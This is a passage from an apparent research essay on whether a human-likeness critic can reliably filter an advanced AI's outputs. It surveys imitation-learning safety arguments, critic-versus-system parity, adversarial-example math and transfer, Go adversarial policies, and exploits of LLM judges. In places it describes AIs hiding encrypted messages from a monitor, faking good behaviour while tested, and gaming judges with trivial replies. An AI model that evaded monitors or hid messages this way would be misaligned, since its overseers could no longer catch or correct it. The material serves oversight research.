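A pure imitator seems to have even less reason to fool a critic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), the computer scientists Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a human. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts the opposite should have to justify every step very carefully.

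If this argument is right, most of an advanced imitator's outputs would pass a human-likeness filter without trying to fool it. The imitator might be fairly safe even if it knew about the filter. After reading that a critic would check its work, it would do what a person might do, which could include trying to cheat, but only with human skill.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no human has had the chance to dominate everyone else, so nobody knows what an imitation of a human would do with that chance. Some people would surely take it. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone would want human extinction, and that in a world with many imitators, one would find it hard to gain power over all the others. The first commenter also thought imitators were probably safe, but for a different reason: they were unlikely to acquire godlike powers. The objection shows the same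 limit of a filter as Cannell's corpse does, because a plan to become a dictator can be a very faithful imitation of a human.

Cohen and Hutter go on to rebut six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. One, which they trace to something Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, is that learning to predict people could produce a dangerous goal. According to this argument, very accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and what to think about, so some part of the imitator must make those decisions with accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so that part will realise this and try to take over.

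They call this part the subagent and ask what it would believe about the effects of its decisions. It could have either of two models:

- In Model N, its decisions affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. The model leaves out anything those decisions might cause after the computation has finished.
- In Model M, its decisions control a computer on Earth, and through it they can affect the outside world.

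Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. A calculation might affect the outside world in another way, such as by making the hardware misbehave, but this is very unlikely to have happened by accident. The first time would have to be deliberate, and the subagent has no reason to try unless it already believes something like Model M. Model N also covers everything the subagent cares about, since the subagent's work is finished once it makes the prediction. If Model N is much simpler, a good learner will prefer it, and the subagent will never think of taking over the world.

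One objection is that Model M might require hardly anything extra, because the subagent must already know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took each of them, including the ones it will reject. Even a perfect description of Earth contains only the action the subagent actually takes. Model M needs an additional rule for altering the state of one particular computer to represent each alternative. The laws of physics don't supply that rule, so it makes Model M more complicated.

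The same reasoning applies to a critic that evaluates the output after the imitator has finished. In Model N, that critic has no connection to the subagent's decisions. The subagent might know that human-likeness filters exist, because people write about them, and still see no reason to take one into account. The argument depends on the learner strongly preferring simpler models and on Model N being much simpler. Both are plausible, but Cohen and Hutter argue for the second without measuring it in an actual network.

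In another of the six arguments, a subagent with its own goals imitates humans during training and pursues those goals only once people start using the system. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this subagent would only approve the work of whatever part of the network does the imitating, which takes no ability, so further training should replace it with something more useful. They admit that this reply is not conclusive.

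A mathematical result also supports the basic argument. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that can ask a human demonstrator what to do, and asks less often as it learns. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human acting the whole time, there is also a limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting instead.

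Cohen and Hutter's case applies only to systems that remain pure imitators. It doesn't cover an agent that seeks rewards but is penalised for departing too far from an imitator, a design that *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) criticises. A useful system also may not remain a pure imitator for long. In an online discussion, one commenter observed that people keep learning as they work on a project, and that an AI able to do the same would need some way to update itself as it runs. It might use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the system earned rewards only for work that got past the filter, it would be training against the critic.

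## The case that it depends on how strong the critic is

People on both sides so far assume the critic has flaws and disagree about whether a superintelligence would look for them. Others, most prominently Paul Christiano, think the outcome depends mainly on how capable the critic is compared with the system. If the critic understands everything the system understands, there may be few flaws to find, even if the system looks for them. A much weaker critic may let inhuman outputs through even when the system isn't trying to fool it.

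### Keeping the critic level with the system

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a setup in which Arthur tries to pass for a human and Eva judges him. He made "rough parity" between the two a condition, and wrote that experiments with GANs had shown the need for it. If developers stop training a GAN's discriminator but keep training the generator, the generator eventually learns to exploit some defect in the discriminator.

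A critic can also be too strong. Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. Since it can fail almost exactly as the person does, it can best avoid detection by failing every time. A filter with a very strong critic would have a similar effect, because it would discard the slow successes, which no human produces, and pass the collapsed piles.

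In a later online exchange, Christiano argued that developers will have to fix an overseer's weaknesses however they train the system. He said that developers who don't search through many actions for the one with the highest score will fall behind those who do, and that any such search will find the overseer's mistakes. Another participant replied that the overseer could run the search more safely than a training process could. Because the overseer knows the particular situation, it can limit how many candidates it tests and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw. That would help, but only if the overseer has some idea where its flaws are.

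Christiano hoped to solve this with security amplification, which combines many copies of an overseer into a group that is harder to trick than any one copy. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a normally cooperative overseer stop cooperating. An argument that corrupts one copy would corrupt every copy that read it, so the copies split a question into pieces and each handles one piece. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that someone picking questions at random would pick Q. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no piece can be an attack, and anything that corrupts the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. Building groups out of groups should make the simplest attack more and more complex, until nobody can find one.

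Christiano also estimated how secure a careful human overseer is to begin with. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds could try about 2 million a year, and he suspected that some deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would not include an attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30, and he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. The method also makes the group worse at some tasks. For example, the group will translate a sentence less well if no one reads the whole sentence. He later added that his main technique for splitting up questions could not work by itself.

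Even if security amplification worked, it might do little for a human-likeness critic. Christiano says it removes only weaknesses that came from the human, not those that the learning process introduced. No human would mistake the altered panda for a gibbon, so that kind of flaw would remain. Some subjective ratings in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* point the same way. The paper rates the main AI's ability to exploit a helper model as medium under ordinary imitation learning and high when the AI imitates an amplified overseer. It rates the AI's incentive to do so as low in both cases.

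### Christiano's question to Alfour

On 11 December 2022 Christiano discussed a similar problem online with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano described a simple way to control a planning AI, in which people rate a random sample of its decisions with help from a supervising AI, and training rewards the planner for high ratings. Alfour worried that the planner would one day have to propose plans too dangerous for anyone to have tried, and he saw no reason to trust the supervisor's judgement of those plans.

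He imagined a supervisor that can reliably evaluate plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns not to propose bad plans. Then it gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends a plan that goes wrong only in the long run, and the supervisor and the humans approve it.

Christiano thought this story skipped the key step of explaining how the planner learned to make a year-long plan, since it has never carried one out either. He asked what would let the planner, but not the supervisor, cope with new kinds of plans. He offered to show that any mechanism Alfour named could work for both. He could list dozens himself, such as deductive reasoning, or a method that repeats a step a few times in training and still works when the step is repeated many more times.

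Alfour answered that developers would train the planner on increasingly complicated real-world tasks until it could discover new methods by itself. It might look up learning techniques on the internet and find that the first nine fail and the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same experience. The two AIs could be parts of one neural network, with one part learning to propose plans that people rate highly and the other learning to answer questions about what those plans would do. If the planner consulted a calculator, both would see the result. The supervisor could make some wrong predictions, as long as its answers were at least as accurate as the planner's beliefs.

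Alfour then suggested that the planner might merge with the tools around it into a larger system, and that people would see less and less of the thinking that mattered. Christiano called this passing the buck. If an AI is hard to align only because it will build or join another system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why that other system is hard to align. Alfour said that AIs would change much faster than human societies have. Christiano answered that they would also get faster at dealing with the problems this caused. They ended the discussion without settling the point, which both thought was worth returning to.

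Alfour never named an advantage the planner would have over the supervisor, which is a good reason to take parity seriously. But Christiano's plan makes the two equal by giving them the same experience and perhaps the same network, and a human-likeness critic that sees only finished outputs would have neither. Even in a shared network, the planner might understand something that the supervisor fails to use in its answers, a problem Christiano said his own research was about. Sharing could also help the planner fool the critic, since it may be unusually good at predicting a critic in its own network.

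Jacob Cannell, who had defended image generators as a model for safe planning, thought it unfair to assume that the critic never changes. He saw no reason to break a potentially good method by freezing the critic, when developers could keep retraining it as the generator improved. If it would be too late to retrain it once a superintelligence existed, they could do so beforehand in sealed simulations. He was also encouraged that AI could recognise images better than people long before it could generate realistic ones.

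Cannell is right that a critic that is never retrained is a poor version of the proposal. His comparison with image recognition is less convincing, because a recogniser can beat people on ordinary photographs and still fail on one altered to fool it. Retraining also happens in rounds, and a catastrophic plan could get past the critic between them.

### Judging and proposing

A critic as capable as the system would not be enough if fooling a critic were easier than doing the critic's job. But people who are hopeful about critics often point out that checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* guesses that this is the main source of disagreement with Christiano, who thinks that checking solutions is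 generally easy.

As Turner and Baker argued, a judge loses this advantage against a proposer who knows how the judging works. Sudoku avoids the problem because its rules are complete, so any grid that satisfies them is a solution. No complete set of rules exists for human-likeness, or for most things people want from an AI. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in training language models on open-ended tasks. So many criteria can apply to an answer that checking them all is impractical, so assessments are incomplete.

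A commenter in a debate about AI-written alignment research made up numbers to show how bad this could get. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits, suppose 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those would work. An AI that picked a promising proposal at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking one that works. More careful reviewing would shrink the pool, but perhaps not by enough. The commenter guessed that 2^250 proposals would survive a day's thought by an expert and 2^150 would survive five years'.

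Another participant objected that the same reasoning applies to human authors, and that an argument in which the reviewer's intelligence hardly matters must be missing something. This participant thought human proposals are better because people who care about the truth draw on a tiny part of the pool, where most of the ideas are sound.

What a system selects for may matter at least as much as the critic's strength. A pure imitator would produce roughly the same range of outputs as humans do, so even a mediocre critic would seldom pass something inhuman. But a system that chose outputs only because they pass might get inhuman ones past even an excellent critic nearly every time.

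The debaters also disagreed about whether recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. One had no doubt that it is. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist, which would mean that most of the work went into learning to judge ciphers. The same debater pointed out that nobody knew how to prove AES secure.

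### Messages the critic cannot find

Encryption could also let a system get past a critic much stronger than itself. In *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, Houshalter gave the second AI more computing power so that it could catch the first one's tricks. A commenter, jessicat, replied with a story about steganography, which means hiding a message so that nobody can tell it is there.

In the story, Bob has posted a public key on the internet, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only his private key can decrypt. He suspects that the AI may be sending him secret stock tips, so he tries his private key on the lowest-order bits of images it has published. The AI expects someone like Bob to do this, so it hides a message there, encrypted with his public key. The message contains real stock tips, along with text that manipulates him into running an unrestrained copy of the AI. The encrypted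 bits look like random noise to the critic.

Encrypting the message takes very little work, but to detect it the critic would need Bob's private key or some way to break the encryption. jessicat argued that "much more computing power" would therefore have to mean exponentially more. The exact amount depends on the encryption, but making the critic a few times larger than the system would not be nearly enough. Another commenter concluded that, in general, altering a distribution in a way that matters takes far less computation than noticing the alteration. The defender has to consider every change that might matter, not only the one the attacker chose.

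Houshalter thought the story very unlikely. The AI would need to output large files and know that someone meant to decode them. It would also have to pass statistical tests, because the lowest-order bits of real images are not perfectly random.

Better methods can avoid that giveaway. *A Steganographic Design Paradigm for General Steganographic Objectives* (Alston, 2017) describes a design that allows provably secret messages, including ones that use public keys. Quanta Magazine explains perfect secrecy in terms of relative entropy, also called KL divergence. If the relative entropy between ordinary messages and those with hidden content is zero, no statistical test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses.

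A human-likeness critic might discard a message that uses this kind of secrecy simply because it reads like AI writing. According to Scientific American, human writing is too unpredictable to hide messages perfectly, whereas AI-generated text follows better-defined rules. Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and their colleagues used an AI program to write innocent-looking chat messages with secret content. An observer might notice that an AI wrote them, but could not tell whether they hid anything. So if the system's ordinary text passes the filter, text with perfectly hidden messages will pass just as often.

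Steganography requires a recipient who knows how to read the message. A plan that is dangerous when people carry it out has to contain the dangerous steps, which gives the critic more evidence, so a stronger critic should still help with such plans. It would not help against a system with an accomplice like Bob. Developers would have to keep that system's outputs away from such people, as Houshalter suggested when he proposed sharing them only with a small group.

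### A critic with 10^30 operations

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* considers what would follow if an AI could pass for human even against a very powerful critic. The critic, which the post calls a detector, can be any combination of machines and people that uses no more than 10^30 computing operations in total. It compares many copies of a particular person over about a year of life, in states such as sleepy, surprised or slightly tipsy, with copies of a machine that imitates that person. The machine passes this strong Turing test if the detector can find no statistical difference. The post assumes that such a machine is possible for every human, because the brain computes some function and other hardware could compute the same one.

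The proof replaces the people who run the world with their imitations, one at a time, starting at the top with someone like the US president. If one replacement detectably changed how things turned out, the rest of the world would have distinguished the machine from the human, which contradicts the assumption that they can't be told apart. So no replacement can make a detectable difference, and a world run entirely by the imitations would turn out just as it would under humans. The author counts this as alignment. The same argument works for the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans, with "best" defined by any goal.

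The proof assumes more than the definition guarantees. A common rough estimate puts the human brain at 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 8 billion people would use up the detector's 10^30 operations in about a day and a half, so the rest of the world can't count as a permitted detector for longer than that. The author concedes that such a detector is overkill and expects a smaller one around each person to work roughly as well. Differences too small to detect could also add up over billions of replacements, which one commenter compared to adding grains of sand to a pile until it collapses. The author replied that the imitations have the same distribution of behaviour as the humans, but that requires an exact match, and the definition only guarantees that a limited detector can't tell them apart.

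Most of the discussion under the post concerned a different objection, that an AI could pass a test and still behave badly when it matters. A clever AI with its own goals could realise it was being tested, act human for as long as necessary, then stop. One commenter imagined a bank that tests job applicants for trustworthiness. An applicant passes, gets the job, steals everything they can and flees. It would be odd to say this person had failed the test. If the bank had advertised on a private forum for brilliant con artists, its test would be almost useless, because they would all know how to pass.

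The author answered that the strong Turing test is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, and that nobody has to carry it out. An AI that behaves differently when nobody is watching doesn't have the property. This answer keeps the theorem intact but gives developers no way to tell whether they have built the right kind of AI. The author suggested looking for the smallest model that imitates the person, since a minimal model would have no room for exotic behaviour. That might work, but nobody in the discussion showed how to find such a model or confirm that it was minimal.

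The bank-teller objection applies less directly to a human-likeness filter, because the filter checks each output before anyone uses it, rather than vetting the system only before deployment. But the filter was trained while the system was behaving well, and it has to recognise bad behaviour the first time it happens.

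## What it takes to fool a classifier, and whether better ones resist

How easily a system could get past a critic depends on how many flaws the critic has and how hard they are to find. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have been fooling on purpose since 2013. Other experiments test programs that play the board game Go and language models that grade answers.

### How to compute an adversarial image

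Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network misclassify it. A picture x is a long list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. The researchers wanted a second list, r, of changes to those values. It had to be as small as possible and still make the network put the altered picture, x + r, in a wrong category l of their choosing. This is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so they used a standard optimisation program to minimise

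c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident that the picture belongs in category l, and c sets the weight given to the size of the change. The researchers adjusted c to find a small change that still fooled the network.

Changes that people could hardly see fooled classifiers on every picture tested. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches.

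Random noise fooled classifiers far less often than calculated changes did. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes about a sixteenth as large made the networks they were designed to fool get every digit wrong. The researchers described adversarial images as "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around a picture.

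A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found the much faster method behind their altered panda. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the list of changes, J is the error, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. Training uses almost the same calculation, but it adjusts the parameters to reduce the error and leaves the picture unchanged. One step is often enough to fool a network. A type of network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

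### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained these results with simple arithmetic. Imagine a critic that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. With weights w, the score of an altered picture is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the alteration adds w·η to the original score.

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the ones with negative weights, the effects add up, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much.

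Suppose a rejected picture needs to score 0.1 higher to pass. An attacker who knows the weights can do this by changing only 1,000 pixels. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each of the 10,000 pixels would need at least 5,500 to change in the right direction, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^23. But there are 2^10,000 possible combinations of brighter and darker pixels, so about 10^2,987 of them would still work. Adversarial inputs are therefore plentiful and can be found by searching in the right direction, but random changes will almost never produce one.

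The gap widens as inputs get bigger, because the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. With a million pixels, aligned changes would be a thousand times as effective as random ones.

A system that does its task without regard to the filter seems more like the person tossing coins. This supports the view that a system poses little risk to a filter if it has no reason to look for the filter's flaws.

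Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts an assumption behind the arithmetic. But Szegedy and colleagues tested real networks and found calculated changes far more effective than random noise, so that difference exists whatever the explanation.

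A bigger problem is that the arithmetic covers only small changes to a familiar input. An input very unlike the training data can fool a classifier without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network that classifies digits, and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above one half. It made an error on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

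A digit classifier has no category for noise. A critic can classify an input as not human, but whether it does depends on what it has learned. Some networks respond only to inputs close to their training examples, and one of these made no errors on the noise. In a more typical network, the score can keep rising as an input moves further from the training data in certain directions.

The errors were also uneven across digits. Of the images it misjudged, the network labeled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. A critic might likewise reject nearly every output of one unfamiliar kind and accept nearly every output of another. Developers can train it to reject the kinds of output they anticipate, and the researchers trained a network to reject all of the random noise. That network still accepted noise they had altered by a single step along the gradient.

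### Fooling a critic without access to it

Both methods require the attacker to know the network's parameters, which developers could keep from the system. But Szegedy and colleagues noticed that some images that fooled one network also fooled others, even ones that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures. This effect, called transfer, occurred between two small digit-reading networks 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Random noise larger than the changes made to those images fooled neither network.

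A system could use transfer without seeing the real filter by building its own model of it. It might train a network to tell human writing from AI writing, find outputs that fool this substitute, and submit them to the real filter.

How often images altered to fool one classifier also fool others depends heavily on the method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred methods under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 images to fool one classifier and then tested them on others. A basic method that takes ten steps along the gradient fooled its target 99.6% of the time, but seven other ordinary classifiers only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. One of the newest methods fooled the same seven 90.6% to 98.8% of the time. The basic method mostly exploits quirks of the network it targets, while many of the better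 ones average over altered versions of the picture, which favours changes that work more generally. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found average success rates of about 90% for most attacks of this kind.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a filter. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and the classifiers had 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so confusing two breeds of dog was enough. The substitute was also trained on the same photographs as its targets, whereas a superintelligent system might not have the filter's training data.

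An attacker also can't easily tell which attempts will succeed. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial image will fool an unseen classifier. A high average success rate may not help a system much if one failure would alert its developers.

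Using several critics at once does little to stop transfer if the critics are alike. Goodfellow and colleagues combined the answers of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Images computed to fool one of the twelve still fooled the group 87.9% of the time.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function f that gives each input a number, such as how furry a picture looks. Suppose there are two categories, with the labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to every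 input:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here E is the average over all inputs. A useful but non-robust feature is a real pattern in the data that small changes can reverse. Training encourages a network to use any pattern that improves its accuracy, including ones people can't see.

To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that a network put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing.

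In a harder version, every picture from one category received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible objects would later lead it to wrong answers. The network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures. The types of network that learned the most from these mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

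If this account is right, a human-likeness filter may have more false accepts than the coin-tossing example suggests. A critic could learn real but fragile signs of human authorship, such as how often people use certain words or make certain slips. A system trained on human writing would have learned the same signs and wouldn't need to search for them. If it imitated people, it would put these signs into everything it wrote, including ideas no human would have had. Its choices would then be far from random with respect to the signs the critic checks, even if it had no information about the critic.

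*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from attacks that use "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks of the second kind exist, and mention an experiment in which another researcher deliberately constructed some that don't transfer to other models. A substitute model would probably not share these blind spots, so a system would need some access to the critic to find them.

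The substitute doesn't have to resemble the critic internally, though. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with two simple networks. One turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of numbers, and gives the score w·φ(x). The other uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any matrix that has an inverse. The two matrices cancel in the score, so both networks score every input the same, and any input that fools one also fools the other.

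Changes made directly to the internal representation, however, transfer poorly if Q is a random rotation. The effect on the second network is on average only about √(2/πH) times as large as on the first, and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. With H = 1,000 numbers in the representation, that is about 2.5%. The researchers found the same pattern in ten real image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, where altered pictures transferred well but altered representations mostly did not.

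The critic evaluates the system's outputs, so the system's attacks are of the kind that can transfer. The system needs only to predict the critic's verdicts, without knowing how the critic reaches them. But the proof assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input. A substitute that agrees with the critic on ordinary writing may disagree with it on the strange outputs where the flaws are.

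### Training classifiers to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Developers look for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each training picture, an attack finds the small change that most increases the classifier's loss. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss, and the attack starts again on the adjusted classifier. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this training cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

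Later classifiers have done worse on harder pictures and against stronger attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the most robust classifier gets right in each of three collections. The attacker may change each pixel value by a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

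| Collection | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.12% |

On ImageNet, changing each pixel by less than 2% is enough to make the best defended classifier wrong on more than a third of pictures, compared with about a fifth when the pictures are unaltered. The defence also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. A critic that lost accuracy in the same way would discard more outputs that are human-like.

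More computing power might not close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained many classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data and used the results to predict how larger ones would perform. It estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 AI chips.

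To find out why there was a limit, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures that still fooled the team's best classifier. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original category. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on all the attacked pictures, close to the predicted limit. Three team members are a very small sample, but other researchers have also found that people are more easily fooled by pictures computed to fool robust classifiers.

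This is encouraging because, if a filter were that robust, a system searching for a high score would sometimes have to make its output look more human to people too. But as Yudkowsky argued, output that looks human to people can still cause harm they can't detect.

The agreement with people also seems limited to small changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images that pairs of robust classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They used an image generator, so the results contained shapes that looked like objects. The search needed only the classifiers' scores, not their parameters. It tried 22 images per round, for up to 500 rounds, and used the scores from each round to choose the next 22.

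Sixty people then chose between the two categories for a total of 1,008 images. The majority view of the others predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another classifier, no better than chance. This was true even of images on which all the people gave the same answer. The design of the experiment didn't force this result, since a simulated classifier that shared human judgement scored over 85%.

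Another 17 robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. There was no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more often. Adversarial training teaches a classifier how to treat pictures very close to real ones, but gives it no direct guidance about pictures further away. A superhuman plan is unlikely to be a slightly altered human plan, so a critic could be robust in this sense and still judge the plan badly.

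Adversarial training can help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images computed to fool adversarially trained classifiers transfer better than images computed to fool ordinary ones. A system that adversarially trained its own substitute classifier might therefore produce better attacks.

### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers may be unusually fragile, but programs with superhuman skill can be fooled too. The best evidence comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level, but it lost even to amateurs.

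The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without practicing against them, and human experts learned to use its strategy. In the best-known version, called the cyclic attack, the targeted program builds a large ring of stones and fails to detect that its opponent is about to surround and capture the ring.

KataGo was far better at Go than the adversary, but lost because of a single weakness. This is evidence against the idea that a critic will be safe if it is about as capable as the system it judges. But the adversary learned to exploit that weakness by training against KataGo over many games. Its wins against other Go programs are better evidence about unseen critics, though it won those games with a trick it had learned from a similar opponent.

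Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training the program on positions that people had set up to illustrate the attack, training it against a series of new adversaries, and changing the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the cyclic attack.

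Go programs should be among the easier systems to defend. The rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and the programs train against an opponent that tries to beat them. None of this is true of judging whether a human could have written something.

### Language models as critics

A critic that reads plans or essays would probably be a language model, and making such models larger doesn't seem to be enough to protect them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) found that larger models without special training were not consistently harder to fool, but that larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. In every model tested, extra computing power helped the attacker more than the defender, although the trends suggested that this might eventually reverse for very large models.

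Giving models longer to think has produced better results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason before they answer. As the models spent more time thinking, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even without adversarial training for these tasks. The exceptions included some requests where it wasn't clear what the rules allowed, and a human-likeness critic would often face that kind of uncertainty.

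Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some systems can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter, however sophisticated, can tell from harmless ones.

In practice, language models have made much simpler mistakes as judges. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers from two models. The researchers designed the reply to exploit the judge, without using the test's questions.

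Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a known solution. These judges often accepted replies containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers noticed the problem when a model they were training against such a judge stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases. The same replies fooled other judges not used in the training, including GPT-4o.

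That model was nowhere near superintelligent, and it found a flaw that many judges shared. The flaw was fairly easy to fix once known. The researchers added empty replies, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the judge became much harder to fool in this way. The developers of a human-likeness critic could do the same for each type of false accept, but only after discovering it.

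## Whether discarding outputs already puts pressure on the critic

A filter can fail even if no one trains the system against it and the system isn't trying to fool it. Every filter accepts some bad outputs by mistake. If the system rarely produces a good output, those mistakes can make up most of what gets through.

### How many of the outputs that pass are bad

Suppose a share p of the system's outputs are bad, meaning that they aren't human-like in the way that matters. The filter passes a share a of the bad outputs and a share b of the good ones. Of all the outputs, pa are bad and pass, and (1 − p)b are good and pass. The share of passing outputs that are bad is therefore

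pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a filter passes 2% of bad outputs and 80% of good ones (a = 0.02, b = 0.8), and it checks an imitator that produces one bad output in a thousand. Of a million outputs, 1,000 are bad. The filter passes 20 of those and 799,200 good ones, so only about 1 in 40,000 of the outputs that pass is bad.

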